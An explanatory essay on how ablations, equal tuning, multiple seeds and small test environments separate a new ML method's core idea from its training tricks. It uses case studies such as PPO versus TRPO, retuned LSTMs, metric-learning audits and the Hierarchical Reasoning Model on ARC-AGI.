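# Separating a new idea from its training tricks: ablations, small test environments and what they show about compute

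## What is being tested when a new method is tried

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a skill from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers nearly always defend a new method by training one model with it and another with an older method, then comparing their test scores. The two models usually differ in more than the method. The newer one may also have had more careful tuning, cleaner data, small technical tricks or a longer run on more expensive hardware. A higher score then shows that the whole combination works better, but not which part caused the improvement. Knowing the cause helps people decide which ideas to build on and estimate how much of AI's progress came from ideas and how much from computing power.

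### What goes into a training run

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. At the start of a training run, the parameters are random and the model is useless. The computer feeds it examples from a data set, grades the output with a formula (the objective) and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the grade. It repeats this, sometimes for weeks. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text split into small pieces called tokens, and the objective measures how well the model predicts the next token. Researchers call the measured error the loss, so lower is better.

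Before training begins, the team has to choose many settings, called hyperparameters. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, causes the most trouble. Training becomes unstable if it is too high and slow if it is too low. Other hyperparameters set the number of layers in the network, or the schedule on which the learning rate rises and falls. The team also picks an optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes.

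Compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run. Researchers count it in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Hugging Face, a company that trains and releases open models, describes how it trained SmolLM3 in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The company built SmolLM3 to be small, with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on 11 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which puts even this small model's run at about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs.

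A method's score also depends on chance. The seed is a number that fixes a run's randomness, including the starting parameters and the order in which the examples arrive. Changing only the seed still changes the final score a little, and researchers can measure how much by repeating the run with several seeds. This noise can be large enough to matter. *Rethinking Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 finding that seeds and hyperparameters could make even the older methods' results difficult to reproduce in deep reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

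### Two points or twelve

The core idea is the one change that a paper presents as the cause of its result. The training recipe is everything else in the run, including tuning, schedules, normalisation, data handling and other tricks. The baseline is the older method used for comparison. If the new run and the baseline also differ in recipe, each recipe difference is a confound, meaning another possible explanation for the gap in results.

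Suppose an old method scores 60 on a test, and a team publishes a new method that scores 72 and reports a 12-point improvement. The new method includes a core idea, such as a new way for the network to combine information from different parts of a text. It also uses a longer learning-rate schedule, cleaner data and a normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Another team then gives the old method the same schedule, data and normalisation, and it scores 70. With those changes in place, the core idea added only 2 points, and the other 10 came from the training tricks.

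A 2-point gap between two methods needs checking against noise. Suppose changing the seed moves each method's score by about 1 point (one standard deviation). The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a gap of 2 could easily be luck. With five seeds per method, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 0.6, and the same gap is hard to attribute to luck.

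Comparisons can mislead even when researchers act in good faith. Most appear in papers that introduce a method, and Herrmann and colleagues argue that these usually favour the new method, partly because its inventors know it far better than the methods they compare it with. They also cite a comparison of methods for predicting survival times. In that comparison, almost any method, including a simple baseline, could get almost any rank, depending on which data sets, performance measure and way of averaging the analysts chose.

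Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a tuning guide for engineers, describes how to make such comparisons fairer. A "scientific" hyperparameter is the one whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. "Nuisance" hyperparameters need retuning for every option under comparison, and "fixed" ones keep the same value throughout. For example, an experimenter may want to know whether a network with more layers does better. The best learning rate generally depends on the network's design, so the experimenter has to find it separately for each number of layers. Otherwise the experiment partly measures which network suits the shared rate. The same applies to optimizers. Two optimizers may both have a "learning rate", but the values that work well for each typically differ by several orders of magnitude.

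Google acknowledges two drawbacks to the procedure. Each fixed setting limits the conclusion, since the result may not hold at other values. Each nuisance setting requires more runs, and a team that tries to tune too many of them with limited compute may tune one option worse than the other and reach the wrong conclusion.

### Why new ideas need tricks at all

It is tempting to conclude that researchers should strip off the tricks and test the bare idea. But an idea without a suitable recipe can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its merit. The example above has a missing fourth run, the new idea with the old recipe. Say it scores 58:

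| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60 | 70 |
| New idea | 58 | 72 |

Under the old recipe the idea lowers the score by 2 points, and under the new one it raises it by 2. Each comparison changes exactly one thing, but the results differ because the idea's effect depends on which other parts are present (an interaction). A team that ran only the comparison in the left-hand column would have dropped the idea, so confounding can hide a good idea as well as make a bad one look better than it is.

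Established methods have an advantage in these tests because researchers have been fixing their problems for years, while a new method may have had only a week of tuning. Hugging Face sensibly advises teams that want a working model to start from a proven design, because researchers at many organisations have already spent years running thousands of experiments to find its failure modes and fix its instabilities.

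A near miss of this sort comes from linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under a set of limits. Its standard tool was the simplex method, which interior-point methods came to rival. *Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) repeats a suggestion by three specialists that if interior-point methods had arrived a couple of years later, after simplex software had improved a great deal, researchers might have judged them too unpromising to pursue. This conjecture about something that did not happen is weak evidence. But the mechanism is plausible, and cases where researchers did abandon an idea for this reason would be hard to find, because nobody writes them up.

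Researchers also have some choice in where to draw the line between the idea and the training recipe. Google gives the example of the activation function, the simple formula that each unit of a network applies to its input. It can be the thing under test in one experiment, a nuisance variable in another and a fixed setting in a third. If an idea works only with a particular kind of normalisation, its inventors could fairly present the two together as their idea, but they would then need to test the combination.

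### Ablation

Researchers usually separate the effects of a new method's parts with an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts one part of a system to see how much performance changes. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the word into the field in the 1970s, in a tutorial on speech-recognition systems. He borrowed it from biology, where experimenters remove part of an organism, such as a region of the brain, to learn what it contributed. Newell's problem was much like the modern one, in that engineers had designed each component of a speech recogniser but nobody knew how much each contributed to its performance.

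Ablation, which means removing a component to see what it contributes, works only if the system still runs afterwards, and many early AI programs did not. By the late 1980s researchers had a way around this. They replaced a sophisticated component with a crude one, for instance a selective search strategy with an exhaustive search, and measured the drop in performance. Ablations of neural networks often take this form. For example, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a current Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and swapped four of its components back to versions typical of the first Transformers.

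In the invented example, the run that scored 70 is an ablation of the new package because it keeps everything except the core idea. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that too many papers propose several changes and omit such runs. Sometimes a single change produces the whole improvement, but readers believe they need all of them. Lipton and Steinhardt also wrote that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method" and that it can require more compute than a team has.

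### Contests and controlled experiments

Hooker, who worked on search algorithms at Carnegie Mellon University, had already argued in 1995 that the trouble lies in how researchers set up their tests. He compared most experiments in his field to track meets. An investigator has a new idea, builds the fastest program possible around it and races that program against the established ones on standard problems. The investigator publishes if the program wins and drops the idea if it loses. Each program includes every clever device its developers could think of, so the programs differ in many respects at once, and it is usually impossible to tell which device made the difference. Hooker called this competitive testing and wanted controlled experiments instead. He drew an analogy with structural engineers, who would learn very little if they only built entire bridges and compared them.

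His own example is the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether the variables in a set of logical formulas can be assigned "true" or "false" so that every formula is true. For the four formulas "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not-x₂", "not-x₁ or x₂" and "not-x₁ or not-x₂", the answer is no, because each of the four possible assignments makes one of them false. Larger problems need a search. The program picks a variable, tries it as true and then as false, simplifies the formulas each time, and repeats this with the remaining variables, forming a tree of choices. The branching rule determines which variable to pick next, and specialists suspected that it was the key to speed.

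Comparing the speed of finished programs could not settle that, because the programs differed in so many other ways. Hooker and a colleague wrote deliberately plain programs that were identical except for the branching rule. They also tested two explanations of why some rules beat others: that good rules lead to subproblems that are more likely to have a solution, and that good rules simplify the subproblems as much as possible. They modeled both mathematically and derived predictions about which rules should do well. Experiments soundly refuted the first explanation's predictions and agreed with the second's.

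Judged as a contest, this study achieved nothing, because its best running times were slower than some already published. Hooker replied that speed was never the goal. He advised ignoring running time and counting the branch points in the search tree, which the theories predicted. He gave a similar answer about tuning. A contest has no good way to decide how much tuning is fair to each side, but a controlled experiment deliberately runs many settings to learn what they do. He accepted contests in development, where the aim is a finished product, but not in research.

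The argument is convincing about what contests fail to show, but less complete about what a plain program shows. An effect found in stripped-down code may shrink or vanish when combined with the other techniques in a polished system, as the table above illustrates. Hooker did recommend designs that vary several factors together to detect such interactions, but the number of combinations grows quickly, since ten parts that can each be on or off give 1,024 versions. This was less of a problem for him because one investigator could run his kind of experiment overnight on a workstation, whereas nobody can train a large language model 1,024 times.

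### Small tests and a common unit

Researchers therefore rely on small-scale tests, which use a simple task or a small model in place of an experiment that would take more compute. Hugging Face made many of its decisions about SmolLM3 this way. Its rule was to make a change only if a test showed that it helped or brought some other benefit with acceptable drawbacks. The company advises adding each successful change to the baseline before testing the next one. It also reports that promising results from small ablations sometimes failed to carry over to the large run.

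Comparing gains across tasks and sizes requires a unit, and test scores make a poor one. Ten per cent more accuracy on a mathematics test and ten per cent more on a general-knowledge test are not the same amount of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting both into compute. They had in mind improvements that come after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator:

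1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its performance without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same compute C and the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute the unimproved model needs to match the improved one. If it needs five times as much, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could often give only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters that can call on a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had used roughly 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. This figure does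 not apply to tasks where these tools don't help.

Gundlach and colleagues apply the same measure to training methods and let it vary with the size of the run. They define the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) does as well as the old method with compute C. When f changes with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and a gain measured in a small experiment doesn't transfer to a large one.

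Gains measured in this unit can still be confounded. Gundlach and colleagues count the training recipe as well as the architecture as part of an algorithm, so a gain of 4 may come from a package of changes, as the 12 points did. A weak baseline also inflates the gain. Suppose a new method reaches some level of performance with 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and a carelessly tuned old method needs 8 × 10²⁰ to match it. The measured gain is 4, but if the old method would have needed only 4 × 10²⁰ with proper tuning, the gain from the new idea is 2.

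### Three views and four questions

Researchers disagree about how to test new methods. Some think much of the credit given to new ideas belongs to tuning and tricks, as Lipton and Steinhardt complain, and they ask above all for stronger baselines and proper ablations. Others would test ideas first in small, simple environments, where an experimenter can control nearly everything and repeat the run many times, much as Hooker did with his plain programs. Still others think only tests near full scale count, because what works in a small model too often fails in a large one, and some things that matter in a large model have little visible effect in a small one.

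The disagreement comes down to four questions. The first is whether removing parts one at a time shows what caused a gain, given that the parts may depend on one another. The second is whether results at small scale predict results at large scale. The third is how much of past progress depended on compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) approaches this by comparing new methods with their predecessors at low and high compute, and separating the advances that need a lot of compute from those that don't. The fourth is whether someone could find the next important idea with little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked for evidence in past work by estimating how much compute went into developing 36 innovations used in two recent language models.

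## The view that tuning and tricks earn much of the credit given to new ideas

Lipton and Steinhardt think that progress in machine learning often has more mundane causes than those given in papers, such as better ways of posing a problem, data preprocessing, long hyperparameter searches and old methods applied to new tasks. But reviewers value technical novelty highly, so a team whose gain came mostly from tuning has good reason to write about the new architecture instead.

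This can happen without bad faith, because inventors know their own method best and may tune the baseline for only an afternoon or copy its number from another paper.

The harm builds up from paper to paper. Suppose ten papers in a row each report a 5 per cent gain. If each method really improves on the one before, the tenth beats the starting point by about 63 per cent. If all ten were compared with the same weak baseline, the tenth may be hardly better than the first. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2009 review that found a similar pattern in information retrieval, the field behind search engines. Papers there kept beating the same weak baselines, with little overall improvement.

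### PPO and TRPO

The best evidence comes from studies that reran old comparisons. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) did this for two popular reinforcement-learning algorithms, TRPO (trust region policy optimization, 2015) and its successor PPO (proximal policy optimization, 2017).

Both algorithms train an agent, here a simulated robot learning to walk or hop. The agent's policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In each round of training, the agent collects experience with its current policy, and then the algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others.

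The hard part is deciding how far to move. Experience collected under the old policy is a reliable guide only to policies close to it, so one large step can ruin the agent. Both algorithms therefore try to keep each new policy near the last one, inside a "trust region". They start from the ratio

ρ = (probability of the action under the new policy) ÷ (its probability under the old policy)

and from the advantage A, an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's usual result. Both try to make the average of ρ × A large.

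TRPO adds a constraint. The KL divergence between the old and new policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, must stay below a fixed bound. Enforcing this takes expensive calculations. PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective to the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two ends of the range. Take ε = 0.2 and a good action that had a probability of 0.10 under the old policy. The objective improves as the new probability rises to 0.12 and then goes flat, so the algorithm gains nothing by pushing further. This clipping is PPO's core idea, and most people credited it with PPO's better scores.

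OpenAI's standard PPO code did much more than clip policy updates. Engstrom and colleagues counted nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out, and that the TRPO baselines lacked. Four adjust the incoming data by rescaling rewards, capping rewards, normalising the agent's observations and capping those observations. Another four affect how the networks learn: specially chosen starting parameters, a particular activation function, a limit on the size of each update's gradient and, on some tasks, a learning rate that shrinks during training. The ninth applies PPO-style clipping to a second network, which predicts future reward.

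None of these tricks depends on PPO, so TRPO can have them as well. Engstrom and colleagues first switched four of them on and off in PPO in all 16 combinations, with five seeds each and a separate search for the learning rate. Three of the four (reward scaling, the starting parameters and the shrinking learning rate) were necessary for the highest scores. Then they crossed the two algorithms with the presence or absence of the tricks and trained at least 80 agents for each score:

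| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the tricks | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the tricks | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the tricks | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the tricks | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between the top and bottom rows, where PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither algorithm uses the tricks, PPO trails by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. Only the Humanoid lead is clearly larger than the noise. So without the tricks, PPO loses its whole lead on Walker2d, most of it on Hopper and more than half of it on Humanoid.

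Engstrom and colleagues go further and write that the choice of algorithm has no significant impact once the tricks are equal, but their own results are less clear. When both algorithms use the tricks, PPO leads by 242 on Walker2d and trails by 224 on Humanoid, and both gaps exceed the error margins. The algorithm does seem to matter, but which one does better depends on the task and on the other parts present.

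The comparison in the bottom two rows is also uneven, because TRPO with tricks was tuned more than PPO with tricks. For PPO, the team took the tricks and most of their settings from OpenAI's code. For TRPO, it searched for the best combination of tricks and added a new one, a schedule for the KL bound. The study set out to expose this same fault in other comparisons. The rows without tricks don't have this problem, and the argument depends mostly on them.

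Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clipping and kept the tricks, again after searching for a good combination. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. It beat PPO without tricks on all three tasks and roughly matched full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid. On Walker2d it fell 425 points short of full PPO, so their phrase "little difference" understates the gap.

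They also explained why clipping does less than people assume. At the start of each update the new policy is identical to the old one, so every ratio is exactly 1 and the first step is the same as it would be without clipping. If that step is large, the ratio can jump well past 1.2, where the objective is flat and provides no gradient to bring it back. In their measurements, PPO's largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the limit. The new and old policies still stayed close as measured by KL divergence, but the KL changed differently over training with the tricks than without them. The tricks and the optimizer were probably responsible for some of the effect that people attributed to clipping.

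### Old methods with new tuning

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tested how an old network would perform if it got as much tuning as its successors. The old network was the LSTM, a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The successors were the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, a design that an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates.

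Melis and colleagues gave all three to the same automatic tuner, which adjusted the learning rate, the regularisation (measures against memorising the training data) and a few other settings. One search took about 1,500 trials. The results below are for networks of 24 to 28 million parameters on the Penn Treebank, a small standard text collection. They are given in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates the model leaves for the next word, so lower is better.

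| | Earlier published result | With the same tuner |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The ranking reversed because the LSTM improved by almost 11 points. The Recurrent Highway Network improved by only about 3, probably because its inventors had already tuned it well. On Wikitext-2, the LSTM won by a wider margin, scoring 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the Recurrent Highway Network. Earlier teams had often reused their Penn Treebank settings on Wikitext-2. When Melis and colleagues did the same with an LSTM, it scored 76.3, so proper tuning alone improved the score by about 10 points.

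They also measured the noise and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was reliable. The LSTM's lead over NAS on the Penn Treebank is 1.4, only slightly above that. Hyperparameter settings fairly close to the best one gave results up to about 3 points worse, so a slightly careless choice could worsen a result by more than the difference between the two designs. On a third data set, of individual characters, the networks performed about equally well.

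The LSTM won the audit's comparison, but Transformers soon replaced it. That doesn't count against the audit, which compared only recurrent networks, but it limits how widely its lesson applies. Melis and colleagues themselves said that when neural language models first overtook their predecessors, the gains were so large that even sloppy comparisons led to the right conclusion. They were warning about the period after a breakthrough, when many teams compete over small differences.

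Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found a worse case in metric learning, which trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers so that pictures of the same thing get similar lists. It is useful for image search and face recognition. Much of the research consists of inventing new losses, the formulas that determine which images the network pulls together and which it pushes apart. Papers commonly reported that their loss beat the 2006 "contrastive" loss by more than 100 per cent.

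Many metric learning papers changed other things along with the new idea. One widely cited paper from 2017 used a newer image network than its competitors, and that network scored 7.6 points higher on bird photographs before any metric learning. Musgrave and colleagues found that the code for a 2019 paper used a setting that added 2 points, which the paper never mentioned. Most teams also chose their settings using the test score, which inflates it.

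Some of the baseline numbers seem to come from a 2016 paper whose version of the contrastive loss used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch. A batch of 32 images contains 496 possible pairs, of which this version would use 16. The same paper set a key hyperparameter of another old loss to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later papers cited these low scores instead of running the old losses themselves.

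Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses in one code base with the same network. They gave each loss 50 rounds of automatic tuning on separate validation data and averaged ten final runs. On bird photographs, the 2006 loss found a correct match first 68.1 per cent of the time, more often than any of the newer losses. The best newer loss scored 85.5 per cent to its 81.8 on car photographs, and 76.2 to 73.1 on pictures of products. Both gains are well outside the noise, so 13 years of work did improve accuracy on these two sets, but only by about 4 per cent.

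Testing every method under the same conditions can still favour some of them. This study used batches of 32 images throughout, and FastAP, a loss from 2019, did badly. With batches of 256, it caught up with the rest. This drawback, which Google's tuning guide attributes to every fixed setting, applies to audits as much as to the papers they examine.

These cases come from three areas of the field, and there are many more. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers that examined how researchers evaluate their methods, and found the same failures in most areas it covered. In recommender systems, a well-tuned version of an old technique beat all the newer methods. In one part of information retrieval, a method from 2004 outperformed every neural network up to 2019. However, we can't infer from the review how common the problem is, because people mostly write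 an audit when they already suspect that something is wrong, and a field with sound baselines gives them little to publish.

### The same pattern in 2025

Researchers have read those studies, but a more recent case shows how little that changed. In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network of only 27 million parameters. Sapient reported 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. The company attributed the result to a brain-inspired design, with a slow module that plans and a fast module that handles details. The announcement drew millions of views.

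ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM that August. The model scored 32 per cent on a hidden set of puzzles, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small network. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes what happened when ARC Prize's researchers changed one part at a time to find the cause.

In the first ablation, replacing HRM's hierarchy of two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, and changing nothing else, lowered the score by only about 5 points. HRM also used more compute than the Transformer, and nobody had tuned the Transformer for the task. Both differences favour HRM, so the hierarchy itself probably contributed even less on these puzzles.

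The outer loop, in which HRM feeds its output back in and tries again up to 16 times, mattered far more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training: a model trained with many passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both used only one pass at test time. Sapient's paper included the loop, but ARC Prize calls it under-documented. The loop also wasn't new, since the earlier Universal Transformer had a similar one.

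Training data accounted for much of the rest. HRM trained on 960 puzzles, including the worked examples (though not the answers) of the 400 evaluation puzzles. Trained on only those 400, it still reached 31 per cent, so most of its ability came from training on examples from the puzzles it was tested on. The team also made up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by rotating it, flipping it or swapping colours. Training with about 300 copies worked nearly as well, and training with 30 came within 4 per cent of the maximum.

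Results on other puzzles complicate this. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, cite an experiment on hard Sudokus with a later, simplified relative of HRM, which keeps one internal state for its current answer and another for the reasoning behind it. Merging the two cut its accuracy from 87.4 to 71.9 per cent. Glass and colleagues then built a single-state model that did better than the original, but some parts of its state change quickly and others slowly, and it reads its answer only from the slow parts. Sapient's two separate modules therefore look unnecessary, though the more general idea of combining fast and slow updates may still be useful, at least for Sudoku.

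In mathematical reasoning, some of the gains credited to new ideas were due to luck. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested small language models whose makers had reported large gains from reinforcement learning. A popular test was AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points.

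A language model picks each token partly at random, so its score depends on the random seed even after training has ended. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 15 points. Two decoding settings control the randomness. Changing the temperature, which sets how often the model picks less likely tokens, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top_p, which excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. One model's score shifted by up to 8 points between computer clusters. The original papers differed in all of these respects, and several used only one run or a handful.

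The re-test ran every model on the same software and hardware, with the best decoding settings for each and ten seeds on the competition problems. Many of the reinforcement-learning papers started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 28.7 on AIME'24. The three Open-RS models, whose makers had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent on several tests, scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7. FastCuRL scored 36.3, but on the following year's competition it scored 27.0 against the starting model's 22.3, a gain that Hochlehnert and colleagues did not consider significant. They concluded that FastCuRL and several other models had overfitted to the older test. Of the models built on this starting point, only DeepScaleR showed solid gains across the tests, scoring 37.0 on AIME'24 and 30.3 on the following year's competition.

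Other gains held up better. Reinforcement learning clearly helped models that had not yet learned to reason step by step, though usually less than the makers' ordinary instruction training did. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, gave the most dependable gains. It raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 12.3 to 30.5 on AIME'24 and from 7.3 to 26.0 on AIME'25. This fits the sceptics' case, because imitation is an old technique and the new ingredient was better data.

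The ten seeds, however, capture only the variation from repeating the test. Each model comes from a single training run, so even DeepScaleR's gain might have been smaller with a different training seed.

### Rules for a fair comparison

The researchers who ran these audits largely agree on what a fair comparison requires. Each method should get the same tuning effort, with settings chosen on data other than the test set. All methods should run in the same code, because implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently. Liao and colleagues mention three implementations of TRPO. The best scored nearly 2,000 on a simulated running task, and another scored only 500. A fair comparison also needs several random seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues ask for at least ten on small tests, as well as published code, prompts and model outputs.

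The old method should also get the new training tricks. Engstrom and colleagues did this with TRPO, and the practice is becoming more common. Before Glass and colleagues compared their puzzle model with its predecessor, they gave the predecessor a different optimizer and an improved learning-rate schedule and searched its hyperparameters thoroughly. This raised the predecessor's Sudoku score from 87.4 to 88.3. The new model still scored 3.8 points higher, and the better training recipe can't explain that lead because both models had it.

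Equal tuning is hard to define when methods have different numbers of hyperparameters, because neither an equal number of trials nor an equally complete search is obviously fair. Suppose one method has two important hyperparameters and another has six, and a team wants to try five values of each. Covering every combination takes 25 trials for the first method and 15,625 for the second. If both get 50 trials, the team can test every combination for the first method but only about 0.3% of them for the second. If both get a complete search, the second uses 625 times as much compute.

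Melis and colleagues suggested comparing methods in "leagues", each with a fixed compute budget, so that readers could see which method performs best at each budget. They also wanted papers to disclose when a method works only within a narrow range of settings.

Fair tests also cost money, and a test run on a small budget may be inconclusive. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) compared HRM and two related models with altered versions that had the same number of parameters in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*. They used a single graphics processor, which gave them far less computing power than the original teams had used. Almost every model solved close to none of the puzzles, so the comparison could not show whether the alteration helped.

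Lipton and Steinhardt advise reviewers to rank a paper that reports one simple idea that worked and two that failed above a paper that combines all three and reports the same improvement. Under the usual incentives, the second paper looks like more work, although readers learn less from it.

### When the trick is the discovery

One reply to the sceptics is that they have only moved the credit from the idea to the trick, and that whoever found the trick deserves it. HRM's outer loop is an example. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) kept the repeated refinement, which Sapient's paper had played down, but dropped the biological story and replaced the two modules with one tiny network. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model, the relative of HRM in the Sudoku experiment above, scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters, about a quarter of HRM's size. The paper won first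 place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. As Neri and colleagues point out, the two models differ in too many ways for their scores to show exactly what helped.

Something similar happened in image recognition in 2018, when a collection of tricks raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established network, by four percentage points and took it past newer designs that were supposed to be better. Liao and colleagues rightly count this as a warning about weak baselines, but four points is also a large improvement, and finding the tricks took work.

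The sceptics can accept all of this, because their complaint is that new ideas get credit that belongs to the tricks. A trick that nobody identifies is hard to reuse. People using ResNet-50 could have gained part of the four points of accuracy earlier if the papers had described the tricks properly.

The objection that ablations slow research down is harder for Lipton and Steinhardt to answer. They concede that the 2012 paper that started the deep-learning boom in image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and that some of those techniques later proved unnecessary. The result was so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for the ablations might not have been worth it. They reply that most papers are different and need only a few extra days of experiments. That estimate was reasonable in 2018 for work on small models, but it does not hold for a training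 run that takes weeks on thousands of processors.

Equal tuning can also hide a real advantage. Suppose two methods both score 72 after 1,000 tuning trials, but after ten trials the first scores 70 and the second 60. An audit that gave each method 1,000 trials would show no difference between them. A team that can run only ten trials, like nearly every team working with large models, would gain 10 points by choosing the first.

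PPO's main benefit may be ease of use. Its inventors wanted an algorithm that was simpler than TRPO and avoided its heavy calculations, and a table of final rewards after a grid search doesn't measure either. Ease of use requires other evidence, such as scores across a wide range of settings and at several tuning budgets. Engstrom and colleagues suspected that PPO was rather sensitive to settings like the learning rate, because its trust region depends so much on the optimizer.

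## The view that ideas should first be tested in small, simple environments

Following the rules for a fair comparison multiplies the number of training runs, and few teams can manage that when one run takes days. One solution is to shrink the task until a run takes minutes.

### The case for small tests

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually test new agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of more than 50 Atari 2600 video games. The agent sees the screen, chooses the joystick moves and receives the points as its reward. The standard version of this test takes more than 1,000 GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for 24 hours), according to Google Research's *Beyond Tabula Rasa*. Because each test takes so much computation, teams repeat it only a few times. Young and Tian (2019) observed in *MinAtar* that Atari experiments rarely use more than five seeds,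 that some use only one, and that even fewer report results for a range of hyperparameters.

Small tasks also let a researcher test one difficulty at a time. An Atari agent has to work out what the pixels show, discover which actions earn points and connect rewards with actions it took many seconds earlier. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical team that believes better exploration will improve its agent on a hard problem. The team adds a new exploration method, spends thousands of dollars on a run and sees no improvement. The method may have failed to improve exploration, or it may have succeeded when exploration was not the obstacle. A cheap task that depends on exploration alone can separate these explanations.

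Cost also limits who can take part. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, put the price of a suitable graphics processor at about $6,000, or roughly 20 months of the average minimum wage in South America. In their experience, major conferences seldom accept a new reinforcement-learning method without results on one of the large benchmarks. This is mainly an argument about fairness, but cost also affects the evidence, because outsiders can check a result only if they can afford to repeat it.

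### How researchers build a small test

Osband and colleagues at DeepMind designed bsuite as a collection of tasks that would each measure one skill. They required each task to target a known problem, leave out everything unrelated to it, challenge current agents, come in a range of sizes and finish within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor.

In the "memory length" task, the agent sees a signal at the first step, either +1 or −1. For the remaining steps it sees only a clock. At the last step it must choose the action that matches the signal, so an agent with no memory is right half the time. Osband and colleagues varied the length from 1 to 100 steps. DQN, an agent without a working memory, learned nothing at lengths above 1. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, did well up to 30 steps but no better than chance beyond that, because its training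 procedure passed error signals back through only 30 steps. A test at length 20 alone would have missed this limit, which is a good reason to require a range of sizes.

"Deep sea" measures exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row at each step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moves left carry none. If the agent goes right every time, it earns a reward of 1, which far outweighs the total penalty of 0.01. But until it has found the reward, the penalties teach it to move left. Random moves find the reward with probability 1/2ᴺ, or about one attempt in a thousand for N = 10 and one in 10¹⁵ for N = 50. Of the three agents in the comparison, only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for exploration, coped with large grids.

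A full bsuite evaluation of DQN cost less than $6 in 2019. Osband and colleagues compare the suite to the unit tests that programmers run on separate parts of a program. They did not intend it to replace large challenges such as Go.

Young and Tian instead kept five whole Atari games in MinAtar but removed most of the visual processing. A 10 × 10 grid replaces the Atari screen of 160 × 210 pixels. The agent receives a separate grid for each kind of object, such as the ball, paddle and bricks in *Breakout*, so it doesn't have to learn what a ball looks like. Extra grids show which way things are moving. There are 6 possible actions instead of 18, most rewards are 0 or 1, and the game ends when the player loses one life. *Space Invaders* has no bunkers or mystery ship.

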